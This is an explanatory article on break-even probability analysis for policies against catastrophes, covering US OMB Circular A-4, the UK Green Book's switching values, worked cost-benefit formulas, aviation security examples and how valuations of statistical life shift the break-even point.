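# Break-even probability analysis for catastrophic risk policies

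## What break-even analysis is and what official guidance says

Break-even analysis is a method within cost-benefit analysis for policies whose costs are fairly well known but whose benefits depend on a highly uncertain quantity. The analyst solves for the value of that quantity at which the policy's benefits equal its costs. Economists also call the method threshold analysis, and British civil servants call the break-even value the switching value. For policies against catastrophes, such as large terrorist attacks, severe pandemics or accidents with a new technology, the uncertain quantity is usually a probability. These events are rare or have never happened, so analysts have few past cases from which to estimate it.

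Suppose a government is considering a safety rule that would cost industry $100 million a year and is meant to prevent an accident that would kill 10,000 people. Officials can estimate the cost from equipment prices and wages. But the accident has never occurred, and specialists disagree about its yearly probability, with some putting it at 1 in 100 and others at 1 in 100,000. A conventional cost-benefit analysis cannot be completed without that probability. Break-even analysis instead calculates the minimum probability at which the rule would be worth its cost. Both groups of specialists can compute and accept this threshold even if they still disagree about the true probability, and they then need to argue only about whether the true probability is above or below it.

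### The concepts behind the calculation

The expected benefit of such a rule is the harm it would prevent multiplied by how much it lowers the probability of that harm. If the accident would do $100 billion of damage and the rule lowers its yearly probability from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the expected benefit is $100 million a year. This figure is a probability-weighted average, and in almost every year the rule will prevent nothing. In this example, the baseline risk, which is the probability without the rule, is 3 in 1,000. The risk reduction is 1 in 1,000. The rule's effectiveness, which is the share of the baseline risk it removes, is one third.

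Net benefit is benefits minus costs, and a policy breaks even when its net benefit is zero. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal rulemaking, warns agencies in *Circular No. A-4* (2023) against using the ratio of benefits to costs in place of net benefit, because ratios do not show which option leaves society best off. For example, a rule that costs $1 million and yields $5 million in benefits has a ratio of 5 and a net benefit of $4 million, while a rule that costs $100 million and yields $150 million has a ratio of 1.5 but a net benefit of $50 million.

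To compare deaths with dollars, economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL). They estimate it from what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, or the extra wages they demand to accept slightly more risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, so the VSL would be $10 million. According to OMB, US agencies typically used central values between $10 million and $12 million as of 2022. At $10 million per death, 10,000 deaths equal the $100 billion in the example.

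OMB states that the VSL measures willingness to pay for small reductions in risk and does not apply to very large reductions in an individual's risk. In a country of 300 million people, cutting the yearly probability of the accident by 1 in 1,000 lowers the average person's risk of death by about 1 in 30 million, which is small enough for the VSL to apply. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the same cut would lower each person's risk by 1 in 1,000, far more than the on-the-job risks from which economists usually derive the VSL.

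Discounting makes costs and benefits in different years comparable by reducing future amounts by a fixed yearly rate, the discount rate. In *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the branch of OMB that reviews rules, applies a 7 percent rate to an ongoing cost of $200 million that begins one year later and counts it as $187 million ($200 million divided by 1.07). Over longer periods, the reduction is larger. A loss of $100 billion fifty years from now has a present value of about $37 billion at 2 percent and about $3.4 billion at 7 percent. The choice of rate alone can therefore change the break-even risk reduction for a distant catastrophe by a factor of about eleven.

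In the first example, the loss is $100 billion and the rule costs $100 million a year, so the rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of the accident by 1 in 1,000. This figure is the break-even risk reduction. How likely the accident itself must be depends on how much of the risk the rule removes. If the rule removes half, the baseline risk must be at least 1 in 500 a year. If it removes a tenth, the baseline risk must be at least 1 in 100, which is the highest figure any of the specialists offered. A rule that removes little of the risk can therefore be a waste of money even if the catastrophe is quite likely.

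### Circular A-4 in 2003 and in 2023

US agencies have used this method because presidents have required them to weigh costs and benefits even when they cannot measure both. Executive Order 12866 of 1993 states that some effects are hard to quantify but still requires "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". OMB's manual for making that determination is Circular A-4, which it issued in September 2003 and replaced with a much longer version in November 2023.

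The 2003 text covers break-even analysis in a few lines. When non-quantified benefits and costs are likely to be important, agencies "should carry out a 'threshold' analysis to evaluate their significance". The analysis answers the question "How small could the value of the non-quantified benefits be" before "the rule would yield zero net benefits?" If the unknown is a cost, the analyst asks how large it would have to be. Agencies should also indicate which non-quantified effects matter most and why. The passage has no separate advice on catastrophes or probabilities, but an agency can still apply the method to them, because a fall in risk that nobody can estimate is a non-quantified benefit.

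In 2023 OMB said more about the method but recommended it less firmly, replacing "should carry out" with a statement that a threshold or break-even analysis "may be considered for inclusion". It also extended the method to effects that an agency can count but cannot value in money, as well as those it cannot count. The threshold could now be the point at which a different alternative becomes the best one, as well as the point at which net benefits reach zero.

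The second change matters because a rule can break even and still be worse than an alternative. Suppose the $100 million rule would lower the yearly probability of the accident by 2 in 1,000, while a stricter version would cost $300 million and lower it by 3 in 1,000. The stricter version's expected benefits are $300 million, so it just breaks even, while the $100 million rule has a net benefit of $100 million. An agency that checked only whether the stricter version breaks even would miss that it costs $200 million more than the other rule but adds only $100 million in expected benefits.

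The passage on catastrophes is often known from the draft that OMB published for comment in April 2023, but it is also in the final text. It covers cases where an agency can estimate the outcome of a catastrophic event but finds it difficult to assess the change in its probability. A break-even analysis could then show how much a rule "would need to reduce the probability of a catastrophic event occurring" to yield positive net benefits or to change which alternative comes out best. The unknown is the risk reduction, not the baseline risk, so an agency would have to defend a claim about how much its rule reduces the risk as well as one about how large the risk is. OMB also cautions agencies to avoid giving the impression that the sign of the net benefits is certain where such certainty is impossible.

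OMB also suggested a way to present the result when two inputs are missing. Its example is a pollution rule that costs $200 million a year and prevents deaths valued at $190 million, leaving a gap of $10 million. Pollution also makes 100,000 people ill for an average of two days a year, but the agency doesn't know what share of those days the rule would prevent or what a day is worth. The rule breaks even if it prevents all of the sick days and each is worth $50, or half of them at $100, or a tenth at $500. On a chart, such pairs form a break-even curve, with positive net benefits on one side and negative on the other. For a catastrophe, the two axes could be the baseline risk and the effectiveness of the policy. This curve is less misleading than a single number because it shows the assumption about effectiveness.

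### Which version is in force

The 2003 text of Circular A-4 is in force. Published accounts differ on whether the 2023 text ended in January or February 2025 because the White House ordered the change in January and OMB carried it out in February. Section 6(b) of Executive Order 14192, dated January 31, 2025 in the Federal Register (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025), directs the head of OMB to revoke the 2023 circular with all its appendices and reinstate the version of September 17, 2003. OMB lists the memorandum that did this, M-25-15, under February 12, 2025. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, a section-by-section comparison of the two 2023 versions, also dates the rescission to February.

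The same list, which runs to June 24, 2026, contains no later memorandum with Circular A-4 in its title. In April 2025, OMB extended the reversal to Circular A-94, the counterpart to Circular A-4 for government spending. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 guidelines for the cost-benefit analysis of federal programs.

According to OMB's *Regulatory Matters*, an archived page from the previous administration, the 2023 text applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to most final rules only from January 1, 2025. It ceased to apply six weeks later, so agencies had little time to follow its advice on catastrophes. Nearly all their break-even analyses of terrorism and other disasters date from when the 2003 text was in effect.

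The return to the 2003 text has mixed effects on break-even analysis. It restores the firmer "should" but drops the explicit advice on catastrophic probabilities, the break-even curve and the warning about false certainty, although agencies can still use all three. The discount rate may matter more than these changes in wording. The 2023 revision had lowered it to 2 percent, according to Columbia Law School's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. Under the 2003 text, agencies should report results at both 3 and 7 percent and may also test a lower rate if a rule affects future generations. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant losses, so a policy against a catastrophe several decades away now has to achieve a larger risk reduction to break even than it did under the 2023 text. The change affects the VSL less, because the range of $10 million to $12 million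 came from the departments' own guidelines rather than the circular.

### Switching values in the United Kingdom

HM Treasury's Green Book, the British government's manual for appraising policies and spending, treats the same calculation as part of sensitivity analysis, which varies an input to see how much the result changes. The calculation finds a switching value, the value a key input would need to take for another option to become preferable to the recommended one, or for the proposal to no longer be worth funding. Testing against rival options is therefore standard in Britain, but US guidance included it only in the 2023 text, which has since been withdrawn.

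The two traditions also differ in when they call for the calculation. The US circulars reserve it for effects that an agency cannot quantify or express in money. A British analyst can compute a switching value for any important input, even one with a good estimate, and compare the two to find the margin of safety. Suppose hydrologists estimate the yearly probability of a flood at 1 in 200, and the switching value for a barrier is 1 in 450. The barrier would still be worth building if the flood were slightly less than half as likely as they estimate. For an unprecedented catastrophe, there may be no central estimate to compare with the switching value, so the calculation provides much less reassurance.

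### What the guidance leaves open

None of these documents makes the break-even value decisive. Both versions of Circular A-4 offer it as an aid to judgment and let the agency choose which unknown to solve for. An agency that assumes the probability and solves for the number of deaths will present a different picture from one that assumes the deaths and solves for the probability, even though the arithmetic is identical. A rule's opponents can also use the method. OMB recognized in 2023 that regulation may impose costs by slowing innovation or the adoption of new technology, and such forgone benefits are often as hard to estimate as the risk itself. Solving for them shows how large they would have to be before the rule should be dropped.

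The largest gap in the guidance is that it offers very little help in deciding whether a rule will achieve the risk reduction it needs to break even, such as lowering the yearly risk by 1 in 1,000. The 2003 text relies on professional judgment. In 2023 OMB suggested consulting outside experts on effects that are difficult to quantify, and described rough order-of-magnitude estimates for cases where the data are too limited for precise ones. It set no standard of evidence and did not say who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is insufficient.

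In the first example, the agency's decision depends on how it combines the specialists' estimates. Suppose the rule removes half the risk, so the break-even probability is 1 in 500. Half of the specialists estimate the risk at 1 in 100 and half at 1 in 100,000. If the agency takes the ordinary average, it gets about 1 in 200 and adopts the rule. If it takes the geometric average, which many forecasters prefer for probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude, it gets about 1 in 3,200 and rejects the rule. If it requires a majority of specialists to put the risk above the break-even probability, it gets a tie. Both versions of Circular A-4 would permit any of these procedures. Legal scholars still dispute whether a break-even value can justify a rule when nobody can say whether the real risk is above or below it.

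## Setting up and solving the break-even equation

Every break-even figure comes from the equation for a policy's net benefit. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, write it for measures against hijacking. With p for the baseline risk, e for effectiveness, L for the loss and C for the cost:

net benefit = p × e × L − C

An analyst who sets the net benefit to zero can solve for whichever quantity is missing. The product p × e is the risk reduction, so the break-even risk reduction is:

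p × e = C / L

This requires only the cost and the loss. An analyst who also has an estimate of effectiveness can divide by it to get the break-even probability:

p = C / (e × L)

If the analyst can estimate the baseline risk but not the effectiveness, the same equation gives the effectiveness the policy needs to break even: e = C / (p × L).

A hypothetical rule costs $2 billion a year and guards against an industrial accident that would kill 100,000 people and do $700 billion of other damage. At a VSL of $13 million, the deaths are valued at $1.3 trillion, so the total loss is $2 trillion. The break-even risk reduction is $2 billion divided by $2 trillion, or 0.1 percentage points a year. If the rule removes 20% of the risk, the baseline risk must be at least 0.5% a year for the rule to break even. If officials instead accept an estimated baseline risk of 0.25% a year, the rule must remove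 at least 40% of it.

The equation treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $2 trillion as being as bad as a certain loss of $2 billion. Stewart and Mueller defend this for governments, which can absorb losses that would bankrupt a person, though they note that analysts can extend the equation to allow for risk aversion. If a society were willing to pay twice the expected loss to avoid the accident, both break-even figures would halve. Doubling L, whose size is disputed, would have the same effect.

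### One name for different quantities

Analysts use "break-even" for all of these results. The entry *Break-even Analysis* in the IADC Lexicon, a glossary of security terms, uses it for two of them. Its sample sentence is about a policy that would have to cut the probability of attack by two orders of magnitude, a required effectiveness of 99%. Its usage note describes the minimum probability of the threat.

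The confusion is harder to spot when analysts express the answer as a number of years. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, studied a US proposal to require people entering by land from neighboring countries to show a passport or an approved card. They divided its cost of $425 million a year by $42 billion, the average loss from a nuclear detonation in a model built for insurers, and found that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one detonation every 100 years. Stewart and Mueller found that a secondary barrier in front of the cockpit would pay for itself if otherwise successful attacks came more than once every 200 years. The nuclear figure is based on C/L, the rate of attacks prevented, while the cockpit figure is based on C/(eL), the rate of attacks that would happen without the barrier. If the passport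 rule stopped a fifth of nuclear attacks, they would have to come every 20 years for the rule to pay for itself.

Confusing the required reduction in risk with the break-even baseline risk produces an error of a factor of 1/e. Suppose a ministry announces that the invented rule has a "break-even probability" of 0.1%, and a panel of engineers estimates the yearly risk of the accident at 0.3%. The rule fails, because 0.1% is the required reduction, and at 20% effectiveness the rule would lower a 0.3% risk by only 0.06 percentage points. Its expected benefit is $1.2 billion a year against a cost of $2 billion. Someone who compared 0.3% directly with 0.1% would wrongly conclude that the rule passes by a wide margin. The opposite mistake, demanding that the rule lower the risk by 0.5 points, makes the required reduction five times too large.

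A similar error can occur with the correct formula if p and e refer to different events. In Stewart and Mueller's model, the existing layers of security, from intelligence work to the hardened cockpit door, stop 93% of hijackings. The barrier stops three quarters of the rest, which raises the total to 98%. Its effectiveness is therefore 5% if p counts all attempts, but 75% if p counts only attacks that would get past everything else. With a loss of $50 billion and a yearly cost of $13.5 million, the break-even probability is about 0.5% a year for attempts and about 0.04% a year for attacks that would otherwise succeed. Stewart and Mueller report 0.5%, but they define p as the probability of a successful attack without the measure, which matches the 0.04% figure. A reader who compares their 0.5% with an estimate of successful hijackings would require the risk to be about fifteen times higher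 than necessary before approving the barrier.

### Years, decades and one-off costs

The break-even probability covers the same period as the cost. Many experts, however, give probabilities for a decade or a century. If the yearly probability p stays constant and the years are independent, the probability of at least one event in T years is:

1 − (1 − p)^T

For the invented rule, a baseline risk of 0.5% a year becomes 4.9% over ten years and 39% over a hundred. Simple multiplication would give 5% and 50%, which is close for ten years but much too high for a hundred. To convert a probability over T years to a yearly one, an analyst takes the T-th root of the probability that nothing happens and subtracts the result from 1. An expert who puts the risk at 3% over the next ten years therefore implies about 0.3% a year, which is below the rule's break-even threshold of 0.5% a year. Comparing the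 3% directly with that threshold would wrongly suggest that the rule's benefits exceed its costs.

Some break-even probabilities exceed 100%. For events that can recur, such as hijackings, these are rates. Stewart and Mueller calculate that the air marshal program, which puts armed officers on some flights at a cost of $1.2 billion a year, needs a probability of 240% to break even, meaning 2.4 attacks a year that would otherwise succeed. They round the program's effectiveness up to 1%, and their unrounded estimate of 0.6% would require four attacks a year. For an event that can happen only once, such as human extinction, a result above 100% means the policy cannot cover its cost at any probability.

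A one-off cost must become a yearly one before an analyst can compare it with a yearly risk. An outlay of K that lasts n years, at a discount rate of r, is equivalent to a yearly payment of:

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Stewart and Mueller use this to convert the $200 million cost of cockpit barriers into their figure of $13.5 million a year, assuming a 20-year life and a 3% discount rate. At 7%, the same barriers would cost about $19 million a year. If the invented rule also required $10 billion of equipment that lasts 20 years, the equipment would add $0.67 billion a year at 3% or $0.94 billion at 7%, raising the break-even probability from 0.5% to 0.67% or 0.74%, respectively.

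If the running cost and the risk are both level over time, the discount rate drops out of the equation, because discounting reduces each year's costs and benefits by the same proportion. LaTourrette and Willis assume a level risk for this reason and because they had little basis for predicting a trend. They note that a rising risk would lower the risk reduction the rule needs to break even. If the baseline risk in the invented case starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year, the rule's costs exceed its benefits in each of the first three years, and it breaks even in the fourth. Over ten years, the average risk, discounted at 3%, is 0.63%, so the rule's total benefits exceed its costs, even though an analyst who tested only the first year would reject it.

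### Side benefits, mixed severities and new risks

Many safety rules have benefits besides reducing the risk of catastrophe. If these side benefits have a known value S, the analyst subtracts it from the cost, and the break-even probability becomes (C − S)/(eL). Suppose the inspections under the invented rule also prevent ordinary workplace accidents worth $500 million a year. The net cost falls to $1.5 billion and the break-even probability to 0.375%. OMB described the same subtraction in its 2023 guidance on cost-effectiveness and noted that the net cost may be negative. In that case the side benefits alone exceed the cost of the rule, and no break-even probability is needed.

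Leaving out side benefits that haven't been valued makes the break-even probability look too high. LaTourrette and Willis cite quicker border crossings and less smuggling as examples under the passport rule. Leaving out costs makes it look too low, and they also mention one such cost, a possible fall in trade with Canada and Mexico. For the invented rule, each $100 million of omitted costs or benefits changes the break-even probability by 0.025 percentage points.

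Accidents also come in different sizes. The expected benefit is then a sum, with a separate probability, effectiveness and loss for each size:

p₁ × e₁ × L₁ + p₂ × e₂ × L₂ + …

One equation cannot determine several unknown probabilities, so analysts usually fix how common each size of accident is relative to the others and solve for the overall frequency. Suppose that nine out of ten accidents would do $200 billion of damage and the tenth would do $2 trillion, for an average loss of $380 billion. If the rule prevents 20% of accidents of each size, it breaks even when accidents of all sizes have a combined frequency of 2.6% a year, which means a frequency of 0.26% for the largest. This is about half the break-even frequency in the original calculation because the smaller accidents now supply almost half of the benefits.

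Averages are misleading if the rule works better against small accidents than large ones. Suppose it prevents 30% of the small ones but only 5% of the large ones. The correct sum gives a break-even frequency of 3.1% a year. An analyst who multiplied the average effectiveness, 27.5%, by the average loss would get 1.9%, which is too low because most of the accidents the rule prevents are the cheaper ones.

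LaTourrette and Willis use an insurers' model that combines dozens of types of attack on several thousand targets into a single expected loss per year, and they divide the annual cost of the rule by that loss. For the version that officials preferred, which cost $360 million a year, an expected loss of $2.7 billion gives 13%. They call this the "critical risk reduction". It is the share of the total risk that the rule must remove to break even, so it is a required effectiveness rather than a fall in percentage points. It also depends on the model's probabilities, which people often use break-even analysis to avoid estimating. When they halved the expected loss, the 13% rose to 26%, and when they doubled it, the figure fell to 6.6%.

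They prefer the overall figure for broad rules partly because attackers adapt. A measure that protects one target may send terrorists to another, and an analyst who looks only at the protected target will count the full reduction in risk there as a benefit. A measure can also create new risks. Stewart and Mueller observe that a hardened cockpit door would protect hijackers who had already got through it, and that passengers might hesitate to fight back if they thought an air marshal was on board.

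If a policy adds a yearly probability a of some other harm with loss M, the expected value of that harm joins the cost:

p = (C + a × M) / (e × L)

Suppose the emergency equipment that the invented rule requires had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of malfunctioning and causing the same $2 trillion accident. That would add $200 million to the rule's expected yearly cost and raise the break-even probability from 0.5% to 0.55%. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the break-even probability would double from 0.5% to 1%. Because the rule removes only a fifth of the original risk, each percentage point of new risk raises the break-even probability by five percentage points.

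### Drawing the curve when effectiveness is unknown

For most unprecedented events, effectiveness is as uncertain as the baseline risk, and a break-even curve can show both. To draw it, the analyst chooses a series of values for effectiveness and divides the break-even risk reduction, C/L, by each. For the invented rule, the pairs are:

| Effectiveness | Break-even probability per year | Equivalent over ten years |
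|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 65% |

With effectiveness on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical, the points form a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens. At any point above the curve, the rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost. If both axes are logarithmic, the curve becomes a straight line, which is easier to read when estimates differ by factors of ten or more. Stewart and Mueller present the same information in tables and add loss as a third variable. For the cockpit barrier, the break-even probability ranges from 4.5% a year (3% effectiveness, $10 billion loss) to 0.1% (15% effectiveness, $200 billion loss).

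The break-even probability is most sensitive to assumed effectiveness when effectiveness is low. Lowering the assumed effectiveness from 50% to 40% raises the break-even probability by only 0.05 percentage points, while lowering it from 11% to 1% raises it by about 9 percentage points. An analyst who can rule out very low effectiveness can therefore greatly narrow the range of break-even probabilities, even without a precise estimate of effectiveness.

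Specialists can mark their estimates on the chart, usually as a region because they are unsure of both numbers. Reducing the region to its center can give the wrong answer if the two unknowns are related. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, the accident has a yearly probability of 0.9% and the rule removes 10% of it. In the second, the probability is 0.1% and the rule removes 30%. The averages are 0.5% and 20%, which lie exactly on the break-even curve and imply a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. But the expected reduction is the average of 0.09 and 0.03 points, or 0.06, so the rule fails to break even. Policies often work worst where the danger is greatest, so an analyst should average the product p × e rather than each factor separately.

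### When a stricter option overtakes a weaker one

To compare two versions of a policy, the analyst applies the same formula to the differences between them. If the stricter version costs ΔC more and removes a further share Δe of the risk, it overtakes the weaker one at:

p = ΔC / (Δe × L)

Suppose a stricter version of the invented rule costs $5 billion a year and removes 30% of the risk. Compared with having no rule, it breaks even at 0.83%. But it costs $3 billion a year more than the original and removes only 10 more percentage points of the baseline risk, so the extra spending breaks even at 1.5%. Neither version is worth having below 0.5%, the original is best between 0.5% and 1.5%, and the stricter version is best above 1.5%.

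In some cases, the weaker version is not the best choice at any probability. If the stricter one cost $3 billion and removed 40% of the risk, it would break even at 0.375%, a lower probability than the weaker version needs, and would have a larger net benefit at every higher probability. Analysts would identify both cases by following OMB's 2023 advice to measure the incremental benefits and costs of successively stricter alternatives.

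A package of security measures can have a much lower break-even probability than some of its parts. For airlines, Stewart and Mueller propose installing cockpit barriers, doubling the budget for pilots who carry guns, and cutting spending on air marshals to a quarter of its present level. The package costs $357.5 million a year, removes about 5.8% of the risk and breaks even at an attack probability of 12% a year. The barriers alone remove about 5% of the risk for $13.5 million. The other measures remove another 0.8 percentage points for $344 million, so their incremental break-even probability is about 86% a year. Keeping air marshal spending at its present level would cost another $900 million and remove another 0.1 points, which would take 18 attacks a year to justify.

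Most of the package's extra cost is the $300 million it still spends on marshals. Under the same model's assumptions, barriers and the larger armed-pilot program without any marshals would cost $57.5 million, remove almost exactly as much risk as the whole package and break even at 2%. Stewart and Mueller did not list that option, and the result of an incremental calculation depends on which alternatives are included.

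### Costs that fall only if no catastrophe would have come

So far the policy costs the same whether or not the catastrophe was on its way. That is true of inspectors' wages and safety equipment. It isn't true if the cost is a gain that society gives up and that the catastrophe would have destroyed anyway, as may be the case for some of the forgone benefits of AI. Call such a gain G. With probability p the catastrophe would have come, and the policy saves e × L on average. With probability 1 − p it would not have come, and the policy gives up G for nothing. The two sides balance when p × e × L = (1 − p) × G, so:

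p = G / (G + e × L)

When G is small, the new formula gives almost the same result as the ordinary one. If the $2 billion cost of the invented rule were of this kind, the break-even probability would be 0.498% instead of 0.5%. For a ban that gave up $400 billion of output and was 20% effective, the ordinary formula would give 100% and the new one 50%. The new formula's result can never exceed 100%, because the policy costs nothing if the catastrophe is certain.

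L must be the value of averting the catastrophe when society has already given up G. If the $2 trillion included the $400 billion of output, the ban would save only $1.6 trillion when it worked, and the break-even probability would be 56%. Many policies have both kinds of cost. If C is the part that society pays in any case, the formula becomes (C + G)/(G + eL).

The second form is older than its use for catastrophes. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published it in 1975 as a guide for doctors deciding on treatment without knowing whether the patient has the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) retraces the derivation. B is the net benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease, and H is the harm to one who doesn't. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), which equals H/(H + B). If B is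 ten times H, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Replacing H with G and B with e × L gives the formula for catastrophes.

The original threshold accounted for uncertainty about the diagnosis but not for the chance that treatment fails. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) adds that chance. It derives the threshold probability of illness as a function of the probability that treatment succeeds, and the minimum probability of success that justifies treatment at a given probability of illness. These are the medical counterparts of the curve of break-even probability against policy effectiveness.

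Medicine also has a version of C/(eL). Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that the classic treatment threshold does not fit cases where the "disease" is the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot. Everyone who takes blood thinners risks bleeding, including patients who would have had another clot, so the threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the share of clots it prevents. If the drugs caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, and a patient considered a serious bleed as bad as a clot, treatment would be worthwhile above a 2.5% risk of another clot. Most safety rules follow this pattern, because firms must comply whether or not an accident would have happened.

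Djulbegovic and colleagues worry mainly about double counting, which happens when the same outcome enters both the probability and the value of the harm. An analyst could make the same mistake with the invented rule. If one accident in ten would grow into the $2 trillion disaster and the rest would do little damage, the analyst can pair the probability of the disaster with a loss of $2 trillion, or the probability of any accident with an average loss of about $200 billion. Pairing the probability of the disaster with the average loss would count the disaster's rarity twice and make the break-even probability ten times too high.

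In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a third choice, which is to order a test before deciding whether to treat. Their model has one threshold between withholding treatment and testing, and a higher one between testing and treating. A government facing an uncertain catastrophe can similarly pay for research into the risk before it decides on the rule. If the invented rule would remove 20% of the risk and current estimates center on 0.3% a year, a study that might raise them to 0.6% could change the decision, but a study that could raise them to at most 0.4% could not, however much it narrowed the range.

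## How the valuation of harm moves the break-even probability

The break-even probability, p = C/(eL), is inversely proportional to the loss L, so halving L doubles p. For the hypothetical rule, which costs $2 billion a year and removes 20% of the risk, L was $2 trillion, made up of 100,000 deaths at $13 million each and $700 billion of other damage. People can reasonably dispute whose deaths to count, whether to count people who haven't been born, and what dollar value to put on each death, though the dollar value usually matters least.

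*HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) lists the US Department of Health and Human Services' central value of a statistical life (VSL) as $14.1 million for risks in 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) lists $14.2 million for 2025, compared with $9.1 million for 2012.

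An agency can also leave a harm out of the total. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, citing uncertainty in the estimates (The Regulatory Review, *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits*, 2026).

The table applies several valuations to the same $2 billion rule. The last two rows replace the accident with one that kills all 340 million Americans or all 8.2 billion people in the world.

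| Valuation | Loss | Break-even risk reduction per year | Break-even probability per year at 20% effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths left out | $0.7 trillion | 1 in 350 | 1.4% |
| Low HHS value, $6.6 million | $1.36 trillion | 1 in 680 | 0.74% |
| Original value, $13 million | $2 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Central HHS value, $14.1 million | $2.11 trillion | 1 in 1,055 | 0.47% |
| High HHS value, $21.5 million | $2.85 trillion | 1 in 1,425 | 0.35% |
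| Central HHS value doubled, $28.2 million | $3.52 trillion | 1 in 1,760 | 0.28% |
| 900,000 more deaths abroad, at $13 million | $13.7 trillion | 1 in 6,850 | 0.073% |
| Everyone in the US, at $13 million | $4.4 quadrillion | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 440,000 |
| Everyone in the world, at $13 million | $107 quadrillion | 1 in 53 million | 1 in 11 million |

The high HHS value is more than three times the low one, but it only halves the break-even probability, because the $700 billion of other damage stays the same. Specialists' estimates of the probability of an unprecedented accident often differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so the choice among agency values will rarely determine whether a policy is justified. The number of deaths has a much larger effect on the break-even probability.

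An analyst who is unsure how to value a death can still include deaths by solving for the value at which the rule would break even. The panel of engineers put the yearly risk of the accident at 0.3%, so the rule would lower it by 0.06 percentage points. To justify a cost of $2 billion a year, the loss from the accident would have to be $3.33 trillion, which works out at about $26 million per death. Officials can then judge whether $26 million is too much without first settling on a single figure.

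### The premium for dreaded deaths

Most estimates of the VSL come from ordinary workplace accidents. Terrorist attacks and nuclear accidents are less familiar and harder for the victims to avoid, so people may be willing to pay more to prevent deaths from them. *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010), a review funded by US Customs and Border Protection, covered 15 surveys on this question. It concluded that preventing a death from terrorism might be worth more than the usual VSL, "perhaps by a factor of two at most", and that the evidence was mixed.

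A few of the surveys found much larger premiums. Japanese respondents valued preventing a death from a nuclear disaster 60 times as much as preventing one from routine fossil-fuel plant pollution, and British respondents valued preventing a death in a rail accident 8.7 times as much as preventing a pedestrian's death. Robinson and colleagues set these results aside because the respondents seemed to pay little attention to how unlikely the events were. This error is serious in break-even analysis, which is meant to avoid estimating the probability. If the answers reflect an exaggerated probability, using them to set L brings a probability estimate back in.

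Only one of the surveys dealt with terrorism. In it, the economist W. Kip Viscusi reminded American respondents how many people died on September 11, 2001, and asked them to choose between policies that cost the same but saved different numbers of people from terrorism or traffic accidents. They valued the two kinds of death about equally, and both at roughly twice a death in a natural disaster. Traffic deaths are much like the deaths behind the standard VSL, so this result doesn't support a terrorism premium. It could justify a discount for natural disasters. At half the original VSL, the invented rule would need a baseline risk of 0.74% instead of 0.5%.

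Disagreement among experts may also raise the value. In three of the surveys, people were generally willing to pay more, or demanded more compensation, when the risk was more ambiguous, again by a factor of two or less. Two British researchers who found no premium for large accidents suggested that doubts that any program could prevent rare disasters might have offset respondents' dislike of ambiguity. An analyst who has already accounted for such doubts by assuming low effectiveness should not also lower the VSL because of them.

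*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* rejects the doubling on different grounds. It recommends valuing deaths from terrorism at the common figure and adding the indirect economic, social and psychological costs case by case. This makes double counting easier to spot. If the $700 billion of other damage in the invented case already includes what people lose by avoiding travel out of fear, a dread premium could count some of that fear again.

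US regulators have recently become warier of multipliers. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its 2024 guidance, which had doubled the VSL for people under 18 to $26 million in sensitivity tests. One commenter had objected that the doubling relied on five articles based on only four surveys, and the commission agreed that the evidence was insufficient. It also worried about appearing to inflate benefits to get the results it wanted. Lisa Robinson, who co-wrote the research the commission had relied on, had told it that the size of any difference between children and adults was uncertain. The case for doubling the value of terrorism deaths is no stronger, since it depends on surveys that disagree and mostly concern other risks.

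Doubling the VSL can at most halve the break-even probability, and it reduces it by less if the loss includes damage other than deaths. Deaths made up between 52% and 66% of the baseline damage in the US government's analysis of the passport rule for land travelers, so doubling the VSL would have lowered the required effectiveness by 34% to 40%. A premium therefore matters mainly in close cases. For the invented rule, doubling the HHS value lowers the break-even probability to 0.28%, so the rule passes because the engineers' estimate is 0.3%. Doubling the original $13 million lowers it only to 0.303%, so the rule still fails.

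### Deaths at home and abroad

A pandemic or a nuclear war would kill people in many countries, and a government must decide whether to count deaths abroad. In 2023 OMB advised agencies that their primary analysis should in many circumstances focus on US citizens and residents. The reinstated 2003 text has the same focus. Suppose the invented accident would kill 100,000 Americans and 900,000 people abroad. An agency that counts only Americans gets a break-even probability of 0.5%, while one that values every death at $13 million, wherever it occurs, gets 0.073%. If the engineers are right about the 0.3%, the rule passes easily when the agency counts deaths abroad but fails otherwise.

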